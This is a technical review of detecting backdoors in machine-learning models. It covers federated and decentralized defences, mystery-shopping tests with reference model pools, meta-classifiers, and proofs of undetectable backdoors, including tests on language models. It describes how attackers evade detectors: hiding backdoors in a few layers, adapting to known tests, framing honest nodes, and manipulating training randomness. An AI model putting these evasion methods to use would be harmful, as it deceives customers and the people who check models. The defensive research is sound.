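Permanently excluding malicious nodes also matters. In the experiment with a single attacker, the backdoor still had an average accuracy of 34% after 75% of the poisoned updates were rejected. ARGUS missed about 17% of poisoned models in a typical test, but malicious nodes rarely escaped detection long enough to avoid exclusion.

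The main experiments used 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, and two of the nodes were attackers. All figures are percentages, and the last column is for an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities.

| Data | Backdoor accuracy: no defence | Backdoor accuracy: Multi-Krum | Backdoor accuracy: ARGUS | Main-task accuracy: Multi-Krum | Main-task accuracy: ARGUS | Main-task accuracy: ideal defence |
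|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, equal | over 70 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 72.4 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.25 | 78.0 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| FEMNIST | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 43.3 | 48.2 |

Parameter distance was good enough on FEMNIST and when data were equal. ARGUS was clearly better on unequal CIFAR-10 data and kept more accuracy on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. Multi-Krum always discarded one of the three updates a node received. Most nodes had at most one malicious neighbour and some had none, so it discarded some honest updates.

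The comparison favoured Multi-Krum in another respect, because the attackers ignored their neighbours' models to protect the backdoor. This made their own models drift away from the rest and become easier to detect by distance. Attackers who tried to stay close would probably have done better against Multi-Krum.

ARGUS rejected between 27% and 40% of benign models on FEMNIST across eight trigger shapes, compared with less than 3% on CIFAR-10. Rejecting these models hardly reduced main-task accuracy, but it could matter more if some nodes held data that no other node had.

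### Witnesses and network shape

ARGUS can work without a benign majority among the models a node receives, but a node can confirm its suspicion only if the sender has another honest neighbour. Requiring more confirmations makes it harder both for attackers to frame an honest node and for honest nodes to confirm a real backdoor.

The next table shows how ARGUS did in different networks on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5. Accuracies are percentages.

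| Network | Nodes | Attackers | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours each | 16 | 2 | 2.9 | 54.2 |
| Three neighbours each | 16 | 5 | 6.1 | 51.1 |
| Three neighbours each | 32 | 4 | 1.6 | 53.4 |
| Ring, attackers apart | 16 | 2 | 2.1 | 49.4 |
| Ring, attackers apart | 32 | 4 | 3.5 | 44.2 |
| Random links, about three neighbours each | 32 | 3 | 0.6 | 51.8 |
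| Every node connected to every other | 8 | 4 | 26.0 | 52.8 |

The weak result in the last row comes from a network in which half the nodes were malicious. Biswas and colleagues required a node to get three confirmations from others before rejecting a model, so all four honest nodes had to agree before any of them could reject a poisoned one. The honest nodes missed 84% of the poisoned models.

The good results for rings depend on keeping the attackers apart. When two attackers sat next to each other in a ring of 16, each had only one honest neighbour, and no other honest node could confirm a backdoor which that neighbour flagged. Backdoor accuracy reached 48.5% at those two honest nodes but averaged only 5.7% at the others. In a test with four attackers among 16 nodes with three neighbours each, one honest node likewise had no other honest node to confirm that a neighbour was malicious.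 Its backdoor accuracy reached 15.8%, but its honest neighbours detected the backdoor in its models and rejected them.

### Probing how a model behaves

Pan and Tang observe that a poisoned model can have parameters close to those of benign models and still behave differently. In their text experiments, the middle layers of the network held over 80% of the parameters. The attackers made those layers match the ones in benign models and put the backdoor in the other layers, so a distance measured over the whole model mostly reflected the layers without a backdoor. Confining a backdoor to a few layers defeated FLAME in the same way.

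Their method checks each received model with inputs that the checking node keeps secret. It uses three measures:

- **Confidence on meaningless input.** The node feeds the model noise, checkerboards or strings of unrelated words. A benign model should be unsure, while a backdoor may push it towards the attacker's label. The score is the highest probability the model gives any label, multiplied by one minus its normalised entropy (a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when all labels are equally likely). With ten labels, a completely unsure model scores 0, and one that gives 91% to one label and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.71.
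- **Stability under noise.** The node adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of an input and measures how much the final probabilities shift. This is meant to catch attackers who train the model to be unsure about noise, since such a model may change its answer abruptly.
- **Extreme neurons.** The node measures the kurtosis of a hidden layer's outputs on ordinary inputs, which is high when a few neurons stand far apart from the rest. If five neurons give 1 and five give −1, the kurtosis is 1. If nine give 0 and one gives 10, it is about 8.1.

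For each measure, the node then calculates how far every neighbour lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). A neighbour's reward for the round is *e*⁻ᶻ, where *Z* is the sum of its three distances. The node averages these rewards over time into a trust score, which starts at 0.5, and uses only neighbours with a score above 0.4.

This is still a similarity test, though it compares behaviour instead of parameters, and it still needs a benign majority. In their experiments, Pan and Tang kept attackers to fewer than half of each checking node's neighbours.

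The formula also looks too strict. By definition, half of the neighbours lie at least one unit from the median on each measure. An honest neighbour one unit away on all three gets a reward of *e*⁻³, or about 0.05. If it keeps getting that reward, its trust must eventually fall below 0.4. Main-task accuracy stayed high in the experiments, but they lasted only 15 rounds.

### Which nodes should do the checking?

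To save computation, only a fifth of the nodes check their neighbours. Pan and Tang model the spread of a backdoor like an epidemic, in which ordinary training removes part of the infection at every step. If it removes 30%, the upper limit on the backdoor's strength falls to about a third of its original value three steps from the attacker. The model's ranking of nodes agreed moderately well with measured backdoor accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49 for text and 0.68 for images).

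The method therefore places checking nodes where they can stop the most infection. In a scale-free network, which has a few highly connected hubs, it favours the hubs and bottlenecks. In a random-regular network, where every node has the same number of neighbours, it aims for as many nodes as possible to have a checking neighbour. An ordinary node gives 50% of the weight to its own model, 45% to its checking neighbours' models and 5% to its other neighbours' models.

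The table shows backdoor accuracy in per cent when six of 20 nodes were malicious. The text model classified sentences from medical abstracts.

| Defence | Text, scale-free | Text, random-regular | Traffic signs, scale-free | Traffic signs, random-regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 75.40 | 59.93 | 72.55 |
| Krum | 40.17 | 36.06 | 67.21 | 76.51 |
| FLAME | 12.07 | 7.08 | 9.88 | 13.68 |
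| Probes, checking nodes placed at random | 28.77 | 26.93 | 12.72 | 11.13 |
| Probes, checking nodes placed by network shape | 9.90 | 19.29 | 4.12 | 5.01 |

FLAME was better than probing with planned placement at removing the backdoor from text in the random-regular network, but it reduced accuracy more. Its main-task accuracy was about 62% on text and 73% on traffic signs, while probing with planned placement had 69% to 71% on text and about 85% on traffic signs.

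Placement made a large difference in the scale-free network. Its benefit was less consistent in the random-regular network, where random placement did slightly better on traffic signs with two or four attackers. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which often differed by several percentage points.

It is hard to tell how much the probes contributed. With plain averaging, a node with six neighbours gives a malicious one a weight of one seventh, or 14%. Under Pan and Tang's weights, all the unchecked neighbours together get only 5%, which would slow a backdoor even if the probes worked poorly. Running the same network with the probes switched off would separate their effect from that of the weights. The weights also rely on the checking nodes being honest, which someone has to establish without a central authority.

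### Cost and attackers who know the method

ARGUS needs much more computation because every node searches for a trigger for every label and every neighbour. It increased the time per round from 21.1 to 77.4 seconds on FEMNIST and from 32.5 to 291.6 seconds on TinyImageNet. The extra communication was negligible. Pan and Tang's probes only require running the models, and only at the checking nodes. On text, the probes took less computation than defences that ran at every node, but on traffic signs the differences were small.

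Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS against attackers who knew how it worked. In all the main experiments, malicious nodes vouched for each other and sent random patterns to frame honest nodes. In a further test, the attackers moved the trigger to a new position every round to make it harder to recover. This lowered backdoor accuracy from 79.0% to 49.7% even without a defence, and ARGUS reduced it to 1.7%.

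Nobody trained a poisoned model specifically to make different neighbours recover different patterns. Biswas and colleagues argue that this would require a weak or ambiguous backdoor, which is another form of the adversarial dilemma. They also suggest, but did not test, that neighbours could compare digital fingerprints of the models they received to check whether an attacker had sent them different models. ARGUS also has a simpler limitation: it looks for small patches added to an image and was not designed to find semantic backdoors, such as one that responds to cars with racing stripes.

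Pan and Tang's results show that probing can find backdoors that parameter distances miss. They do not show how well probing withstands attackers who prepare for it, because the attackers they tested adapted only to distance and angle filters. Pan and Tang argue that keeping the probes secret makes targeted evasion practically impossible. However, an attacker who knows the three measures could practise on inputs similar to the secret ones, just as an attacker facing CrowdGuard might not need the honest clients' images. Pan and Tang also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish poisoned models from unusual honest ones when nodes' data differ too much.

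## Mystery shopping: comparing a suspect model with a pool of reference models

All the models compared so far had a common history. In federated learning, every local model starts from the same global model, and neighbours in a decentralized network repeatedly average their models. A customer who orders a finished model from a company has no model with a shared history to compare it with. The customer can train other models on the same data, but these start from different random parameters, so the distance between two models' parameters means very little.

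### Why parameter distance fails without a common start

A network with two inputs and two hidden units (neurons in an inner layer) is enough to show the problem. The first hidden unit computes *x*₁ and the second computes 2*x*₂, and each outputs zero if its value is negative. The network then adds three times the first unit's output to the second unit's output. Its parameters, listed unit by unit with the two output weights last, are (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 1). The table compares this network with two others.

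| Network | Parameters | Answer for the input (1, 1) | Euclidean distance to the original | Cosine distance to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden units swapped | (0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3) | 5 | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| Sign of the last weight reversed | (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, −1) | 1 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

The swapped network gives the same answer as the original for every input, because the order in which it adds up the hidden units doesn't matter. But by either distance it is farther from the original than the third network, which computes a different function. A detector that relied on these distances would therefore flag the swapped network instead of the third.

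A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and each further hidden layer multiplies the total by its own number of orders. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) represents a reordering as a pair of matrix products. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ hold the weights on either side of a hidden layer, reordering replaces them with *W*₁*P* and *P*⁻¹*W*₂, where *P* shuffles the units and *P*⁻¹ undoes the shuffling.

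One remedy is to reorder the units of one network to match the other before measuring the distance, but this does not always work. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives an example of two tiny networks that both classify their data perfectly, yet for every reordering, accuracy drops somewhere on the straight line between their parameters. The two networks solve the same task in different ways, so their parameters still differ after the best alignment.

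Another remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size. In the example above, sorting gives (0, 0, 1, 2) and (1, 3) for both the original and the swapped network. But it gives the same lists for a network in which only the output weights are swapped, and that network outputs 7 for the input (1, 1). Sorting therefore removes not only the arbitrary order but also some information that affects the output.

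Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report a test of this trade-off in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their weights, with and without sorting. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

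| Task and network | Starting parameters | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
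| Street scenes, vision transformer | pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped in three of the four cases where the networks had started from random parameters. It made results worse where they had started from pretrained parameters, because their units were already in matching order and sorting only discarded information.

### Who checks whom

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, avoid the problem by comparing models' behaviour instead of their parameters. The mystery shopper is a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models for others. It gives the company a dataset and exact training instructions, then tests the finished model for a backdoor but never puts it to use.

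Parallel computation and rounding errors make it impossible or very expensive to repeat a training run exactly, so the authority cannot check a provider's model by running the same instructions itself and looking for an identical result. Even an honest provider's model will differ from the authority's, and the authority has to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The backdoors in this study are semantic. A dishonest provider adds training pictures of something unrelated to the task and labels them as an existing class, so a classifier of animals and vehicles might label fruit as "horse". Detectors that search for a small trigger pattern fail because the triggered images don't contain one.

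### From a pool of models to a verdict

The authority needs examples of both honest and dishonest work, and it produces them on computers it trusts:

1. It trains 14 benign models according to the instructions. They differ only in the random numbers that set the initial parameters and the order of the training data.
2. It trains 14 poisoned models. For each, it picks a class at random and adds unrelated images to it. For CIFAR-10, these come from a random group of classes in CIFAR-100, such as fruit and vegetables.
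3. It feeds the same images to the suspect model and to each benign reference model. For each image, it computes the cosine distance between the two models' final-layer scores, which contain one number per label.
4. It takes the standard deviation of these distances over all the images as the distance between the two models.
5. It takes the median of the suspect's distances to the benign models. If this score is above a threshold, it concludes that the suspect is poisoned.

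The final layer does not suffer from reordering, because the labels fix the position of every output.

Berta and colleagues tried every combination of five measures of distance on a single image, four ways of summarising those distances across images and five sets of images. The cosine distance between final-layer scores was the most reliable measure. The standard deviation was a good summary, although it is an odd kind of distance. If two models differ by 0.1 on each of ten images, the standard deviation is 0. If they agree on nine images and differ by 1 on the tenth, the average difference is still 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.3. The standard deviation therefore responds to uneven disagreement, which one would expect from a model that has learned something extra about a few kinds of image.

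The poisoned reference models serve only to set the threshold. The authority chooses the value that maximises Youden's *J*:

*J* = 1 − (share of poisoned models missed) − (share of benign models rejected)

Suppose four benign models score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, and four poisoned models score 0.18, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. A threshold between 0.15 and 0.18 catches every poisoned model but rejects one benign model, so *J* is 0.75. A threshold between 0.20 and 0.25 rejects no benign model but misses one poisoned model, so *J* is also 0.75. The procedure breaks the tie by choosing the midpoint of the higher range, 0.225, which favours the provider. An authority that cared more about missed backdoors could replace *J* with another criterion.

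With equal numbers of benign and poisoned models, accuracy is (*J* + 1) / 2, so a *J* of 0.86 means 93% accuracy.

### Accuracy by dataset and type of image

The authority can show the models training images, ordinary test images or random noise. It can also alter test images to mislead the models under comparison ("adversarial" images) or generate "inverted" images from the suspect model. To generate inverted images, it searches for inputs that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents internally differently from that class's real examples. If the model has a backdoor, some of these inputs may resemble the attacker's images. For a poisoned model that labelled fruit and vegetables as horses, the search produced fruit-like pictures.

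The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 28, calculated from the published values of *J*. Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models in a pool against the other 27. Imagenette contains ten easily distinguished classes of photograph, Imagewoof contains dog breeds, and VGGFace2 contains faces, in this case of 100 people. The "adversarial training" columns are for models trained on slightly altered images to stop small changes to an image from causing errors.

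| Images shown | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training | Imagewoof, ordinary training | VGGFace2, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 | 20 | 21 |
| Adversarial | 26 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 25 | 19 |
| Inverted | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 22 | 15 |
| Training | 25 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 18 | 24 |
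| Random noise | 25 | 23 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 8 |

Guessing would give 14 correct verdicts on average, and 19 or more less than 5% of the time. Ordinary test images worked well on the first two datasets even though they contain no trigger. Semantic backdoors evidently leave a trace in a model's scores for normal images, as CrowdGuard found for hidden layers. In many of the poisoned models, the backdoor also drew unrelated images in general, not only the attacker's, toward the attacked class.

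Adversarial training made detection easier, so Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority request it. Despite the perfect scores on 28 models, the true accuracy could be lower, since the 95% confidence interval extends down to 90%.

The best type of image varied by dataset. Training images were among the weaker choices for Imagenette and Imagewoof but the best for faces, where inverted images did hardly better than guessing. An authority can test the image types on its own pool before placing an order, but picking the best of several on only 28 models will make the method look somewhat better than it is.

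The method also worked with other architectures. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, using test images, it gave 28 correct verdicts each for a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, and 26 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Poisoning all ten classes at once made detection even easier.

Most existing detectors did poorly on these backdoors. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, gave 19 correct verdicts on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and at most 14 in each of the other pools of CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models. ModelDiff, an older measure of similarity between two models, did much better when Berta and colleagues used it in their own procedure, with 23 to 28 correct verdicts in all but one of the same pools. So the reference pool seems to account for much of their procedure's success.

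### What the authority has to know

The authority needs the complete clean training set, the architecture and every detail of the training instructions. A server in federated learning could not use this method because it has none of the clients' data, and a customer who buys a model trained on private data could not use it either. The method suits an inspector who designs the task and can therefore also choose a dataset and architecture that make backdoors easy to find.

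A provider that trains for fewer rounds than agreed to save money could also produce an unusual model, so a large distance does not prove that the provider planted a backdoor. Berta and colleagues reply that such a provider is also cheating its customers. That is fair, but an authority would need to know which offence it had found before acting.

Building the pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse it for many providers as long as the task stays secret. A provider that recognises the order can deliver a model without a backdoor, and the authority cannot tell from a clean result whether the models that the provider trains for other customers are backdoored.

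The authority has to build its poisoned reference models without knowing which unrelated images a real attacker would choose. In the experiments, each suspect's backdoor differed from most of those in the pool, but all the backdoors used images from the same collection. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not cover the open-ended range of possible backdoors.

### A provider who knows the test

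Berta and colleagues also tested a provider who knows the exact detection method, including how it measures distance, and trains the poisoned model to evade it. The suspects were 25 benign and 25 poisoned models, and 15 of the poisoned ones came from this adaptive provider. The authority had 180 reference models, including some adapted ones.

| Detector | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Reference pool, inverted images | 86% |
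| Reference pool, test images | 74% |
| Universal Litmus Patterns, a trained classifier | 64% |
| K-Arm | 50% |

Test images lost their advantage, presumably because the provider could make the model behave normally on ordinary images. The provider has less control over inverted images, which the authority generates only after it receives the model. With 28 reference models instead of 180, inverted images still gave 84% on average. They also worked fairly well when the authority set its threshold without any adapted models.

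Providers who hid the backdoor most thoroughly also weakened it, in line with the adversarial dilemma. The evaluation left out poisoned models with a backdoor accuracy below 25%. These results concern one attack, and Berta and colleagues do not rule out a better one.

### Classifiers that learn what a poisoned model looks like

A reference pool can also serve as training data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a small neural network to classify other networks as benign or backdoored. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, needs 2,048 benign models and 2,048 with a wide variety of randomly generated backdoors, far more than mystery shopping needs. The defender trains these models on a small clean dataset, in most tests only 2% of the original training data, so they can be much less accurate than the suspect.

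The classifier receives only a model's outputs for ten inputs, which amount to 100 numbers for a model with ten labels. The inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the classifier until the outputs separate backdoored from benign models as well as possible. The classifier can learn any pattern in the outputs that distinguishes backdoored models, rather than measuring how far the outputs lie from those of a benign model.

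The classifier's average AUC was about 0.97 across images, speech, electricity records and text. Training it and the 4,096 example models took around 14 hours for MNIST, after which checking a suspect took less than three milliseconds. The design needs backdoored examples, because a version trained only on benign models, which looks for anything unusual, did no better than guessing in some tests.

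A trained classifier might fail on backdoors unlike its examples. Xu and colleagues tested new trigger shapes, new ways of installing a backdoor and a new goal in which every class changes to the next one. The AUC stayed at 0.89 or above in these tests, and was between 0.81 and 0.90 with unfamiliar network architectures. All the triggers were still patterns or words added to an input, so these results do not cover semantic backdoors. Universal Litmus Patterns, the similar method in the table above, reached only 64% on semantic backdoors, but it normally trains on more than a thousand models and is designed for triggers that also appeared in training.

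An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier always evaded the basic version. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second version that draws part of the classifier at random after the attacker has committed to a model. Its AUC under attack ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and averaged 0.89. Inverted images protect the mystery shopper similarly because the provider cannot see the exact test in advance.

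Other classifiers examine the weights directly. They can use statistics that stay the same when the units are reordered, such as the singular values in FedMAST. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for one such method on two sets of malware detectors, but 0.75 on object-detection models. They found that weight analysis became less effective as networks grew, because a large network has more room for a backdoor to be spread out.

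### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls the whole training process may be able to hide a backdoor from every efficient test, not just a particular one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors exist. A test is efficient, in the usual cryptographic sense, if the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In their setting, a company trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The results depend on what the checker can see.

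| What the checker can see | Models covered | Assumption | What the checker cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
| All weights and the training data | Random Fourier feature networks (one hidden layer of cosine units) | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
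| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard | Distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. No one has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. The first result uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find a triggered input by querying the model, a checker would in effect have to forge a signature.

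The other two results rest on more specific problems. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and they underlie much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA involves finding a direction that depends on only a few variables and along which otherwise random data vary unusually strongly. In both cases, the company uses the agreed training procedure and data, and manipulates only the random numbers.

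A pool of reference models would not help with these networks, because the backdoored model's score on any efficient measure would still look like a benign model's, however many benign models the checker had time to train. This is a stronger result than the earlier argument that many models share the same few summary numbers, because it covers every efficient test, including those that use all the weights.

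### Why practical backdoors may still be detectable

The theorems show only that an attacker can build certain hidden backdoors. The detectors above still find many of the backdoors that attackers usually build.

The first result also protects the backdoor only against a checker who cannot read the weights, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to conceal the signature check there. The results for visible weights cover only networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained networks have no such distribution, and that in deeper networks a hidden signal must also pass through several layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoors would survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting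 all of a network's weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since extended undetectable backdoors to some networks with more than one hidden layer. Even a checker with all the weights and unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling their backdoored models from honest ones. The first layer must consist of fixed random weights that compress the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Their backdoor also has a different effect, which is to let the key holder find, for any input, a very different one that produces almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key could efficiently find changes to an input at least as effective as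 the secret ones, so that backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

Most of the attacks in the experiments described here work through poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a trigger that is too hard for that defender to learn.

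Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's model learned the simpler rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. With the other rule, which was designed to be hard to learn, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

This result is about reconstructing a trigger from labelled examples. A server or a mystery shopper does not have these examples, so the result does not guarantee that they can detect a backdoor. It also does not cover attackers who set the weights directly or manipulate the random numbers.

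Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could guard against manipulated random numbers by supplying the numbers themselves and requiring the provider to prove that it used them. Producing the proof would take the provider considerably more work than the training itself. A verifier would also need to be able to check the training step by step, whereas the mystery shopping study starts from the observation that providers cannot easily reproduce even their own results.

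## How the cases compare

The table compares the detectors. The column on attackers gives the strongest attacker tried against each detector, whether in the detector's own paper or elsewhere, and the result.

| Detector | What it compares | Reference | Data the checker needs | Benign share assumed | Strongest attacker tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, FLAME | Updates or whole models | The other clients | None | More than half | Knew the benign updates; defeated both | Many benign models rejected |
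| FoolsGold | Output layers of summed updates | The other clients | None | No minimum, but attackers must resemble each other | Made the output layer look benign; succeeded | One stored sum per client |
| FLTrust | Directions of updates | The server's own update | About 100 clean examples | No minimum | Matched benign distances; largely succeeded | One extra model to train per round |
| MESAS | Six measures of every layer | Global model, then the other clients' values | None | More than half | Tried to match several measures at once; failed on COUNT | 24 seconds per round |
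| CrowdGuard | Hidden-layer outputs | Global model and the voter's own model | The clients' data | More than half of trainers and of voters | Imitated benign outputs without the others' data; failed | Enclaves, and every model sent to every client |
| Multi-Metrics | Three whole-model distances | Global model, then the other clients' values | None | More than half | Knew the benign updates; succeeded | A fixed share of models always rejected |
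| FedSurrogate | Layers where clients disagree most | Majority cluster and past scores | None | More than half | Knew the whole defence; failed | Up to 16% of benign models rejected |
| FedMAST | 22 features of each update | Other clients and past updates | None, but a clean history helps | More than half | Disguised size, direction and layers; failed | Up to 24% of benign models rejected |
| ARGUS | Triggers that different nodes recover | Findings of other neighbours | Each node's own images | One more honest neighbour of the sender | Moved the trigger every round; failed | Rounds four to nine times as long |
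| Mystery shopping | Final-layer scores | Models the authority trains | The full training set | None | Knew the test; 86% of verdicts still correct | About 100 times the cost of one model |

Every detector relies on something assumed to be trustworthy, and the table shows what each one uses. Most rely on the other clients, which requires no clean data but does require a benign majority. FLTrust and mystery shopping use clean data instead of relying on a majority, while FoolsGold relies on an assumption about the attackers.

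The outcomes in the table are hard to compare because the defenses faced attackers of very unequal strength. An attacker who knew the benign updates defeated Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics. MESAS, CrowdGuard, FedSurrogate and FedMAST have not faced that attacker, so their better record may only reflect weaker attacks.

Rejecting benign models is a more serious problem than running time, especially if the same honest clients lose their influence round after round. Most of the detectors take only seconds, and the server has to wait for clients to train anyway.

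### How often does a round lack a benign majority?

The main tests of MESAS and CrowdGuard used exactly nine attackers among twenty clients, which guaranteed a benign majority. If a server draws its clients at random, the group it draws may not have a benign majority.

Suppose that 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20 for each round. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability of drawing exactly *k* attackers:

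*P*(*k*) = *C*(45, *k*) × *C*(55, 20 − *k*) / *C*(100, 20)

where *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding up the probabilities from *k* = 10 to *k* = 20 gives 39.9%. Attackers outnumber benign clients in 22.5% of rounds and equal them in another 17.4%. A tie is enough to break the assumption, since there is then no larger group to trust.

With 20 malicious clients instead of 45, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.065%, or about one round in 1,500. The next table shows how quickly the probability changes between 20 and 45 malicious clients.

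| Malicious clients among 100 | No benign majority, 10 drawn | No benign majority, 20 drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.065% |
| 30 | 14% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 36% | 22% |
| 45 | 50% | 40% |

A detector that can handle nine attackers in a round of twenty therefore cannot handle a population in which 45% of clients are malicious. If one bad round in a thousand is acceptable, the limit is closer to 20%. Increasing the round size reduces the risk only slowly. With 45 malicious clients, 21% of rounds still lack a benign majority when the server draws 50 clients instead of 20.

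A failure rate of 0.065% per round gives a 48% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 rounds. The harm from one failure depends on the attack, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to install their backdoor under plain averaging.

The same problem arises again in CrowdGuard if the server asks only some of the clients to vote. Rieger and colleagues calculated the risk for voters drawn from 1,000 clients, counting only draws in which more than half of the voters are malicious. They conclude that the risk is negligible for small shares of attackers, even with 50 voters. With 50 voters, their formula gives a risk of about 0.07% if 30% of the clients are malicious, but 19% if 45% are, the share in CrowdGuard's own default experiment.

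### One setup for attacks and defences

*BackFed* compares many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its July 2025 results include Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLDetector, but none of the newer detectors in the table above.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ten of 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random in each round. The data were unevenly split (α = 0.5), and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The attackers did not know which defence the server used. By the calculation above, the chance that a round lacked a benign majority was below one in a thousand, so the detectors had nearly ideal conditions in that respect.

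The table compares the results with the main experiment of Krauß and Dmitrienko, which also used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a pixel trigger. It gives backdoor accuracy in per cent. The *BackFed* figures are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A3FL and IBA are the two attacks that optimise their triggers.

| Defence | Krauß and Dmitrienko: pixel trigger | *BackFed*: pixel trigger | *BackFed*: A3FL | *BackFed*: IBA |
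|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.94 | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Krum | 83.53 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.05 | 12.2 | 60.5 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 1.85 | 86.5 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 79.17 | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100 |
| FLDetector | – | 51.9 | 93.5 | 100 |

Against the pixel trigger, the two studies rank the defences in almost opposite order. Krum was the worst defence and FoolsGold the best in Krauß and Dmitrienko's study, while in *BackFed* Krum was the best and FoolsGold the worst. The number of attackers per round probably explains much of this. Krauß and Dmitrienko had nine attackers, whose updates were so similar that Krum favoured them and FoolsGold recognised them. In *BackFed*, about 60% of the rounds with any attacker had only one, a case that Krum handles well and FoolsGold handles worst. The attackers in *BackFed* also held different data from one another, which made their updates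 less alike.

Krum did badly again when the attackers enlarged their updates and submitted them in a single round. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.8% because the enlarged updates were closer to one another than to the benign ones. A simple limit on the length of updates reduced backdoor accuracy to zero in the same test.

FLAME again did worse than no defence. It caught only 11.5% of the poisoned models, and only 4.1% of the models it rejected were poisoned. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the models are poisoned on average, so rejecting models at random would have been more accurate. These figures imply that FLAME rejected about four in ten models, nearly all of them benign, which raised the share of poisoned models among those averaged from about 15% to more than 20%.

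Multi-Krum caught 83% of the poisoned models, but the benchmark gave it the number of attackers in every round, information a real server would not have. Even with that information, it caught only 26.3% on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. FLAME caught 69.4% on FEMNIST but rejected about half of all models.

FLDetector caught exactly 20% of the attackers in each of the benchmark's five CIFAR-10 attacks, and 40% of its rejections were correct each time. Identical figures for such different attacks suggest that it was reacting to something other than the attacks. A detector that flagged the same five clients each time, two of whom happened to be malicious, could produce these figures. Its predictions may also have been poor because each client took part in only about one round in ten.

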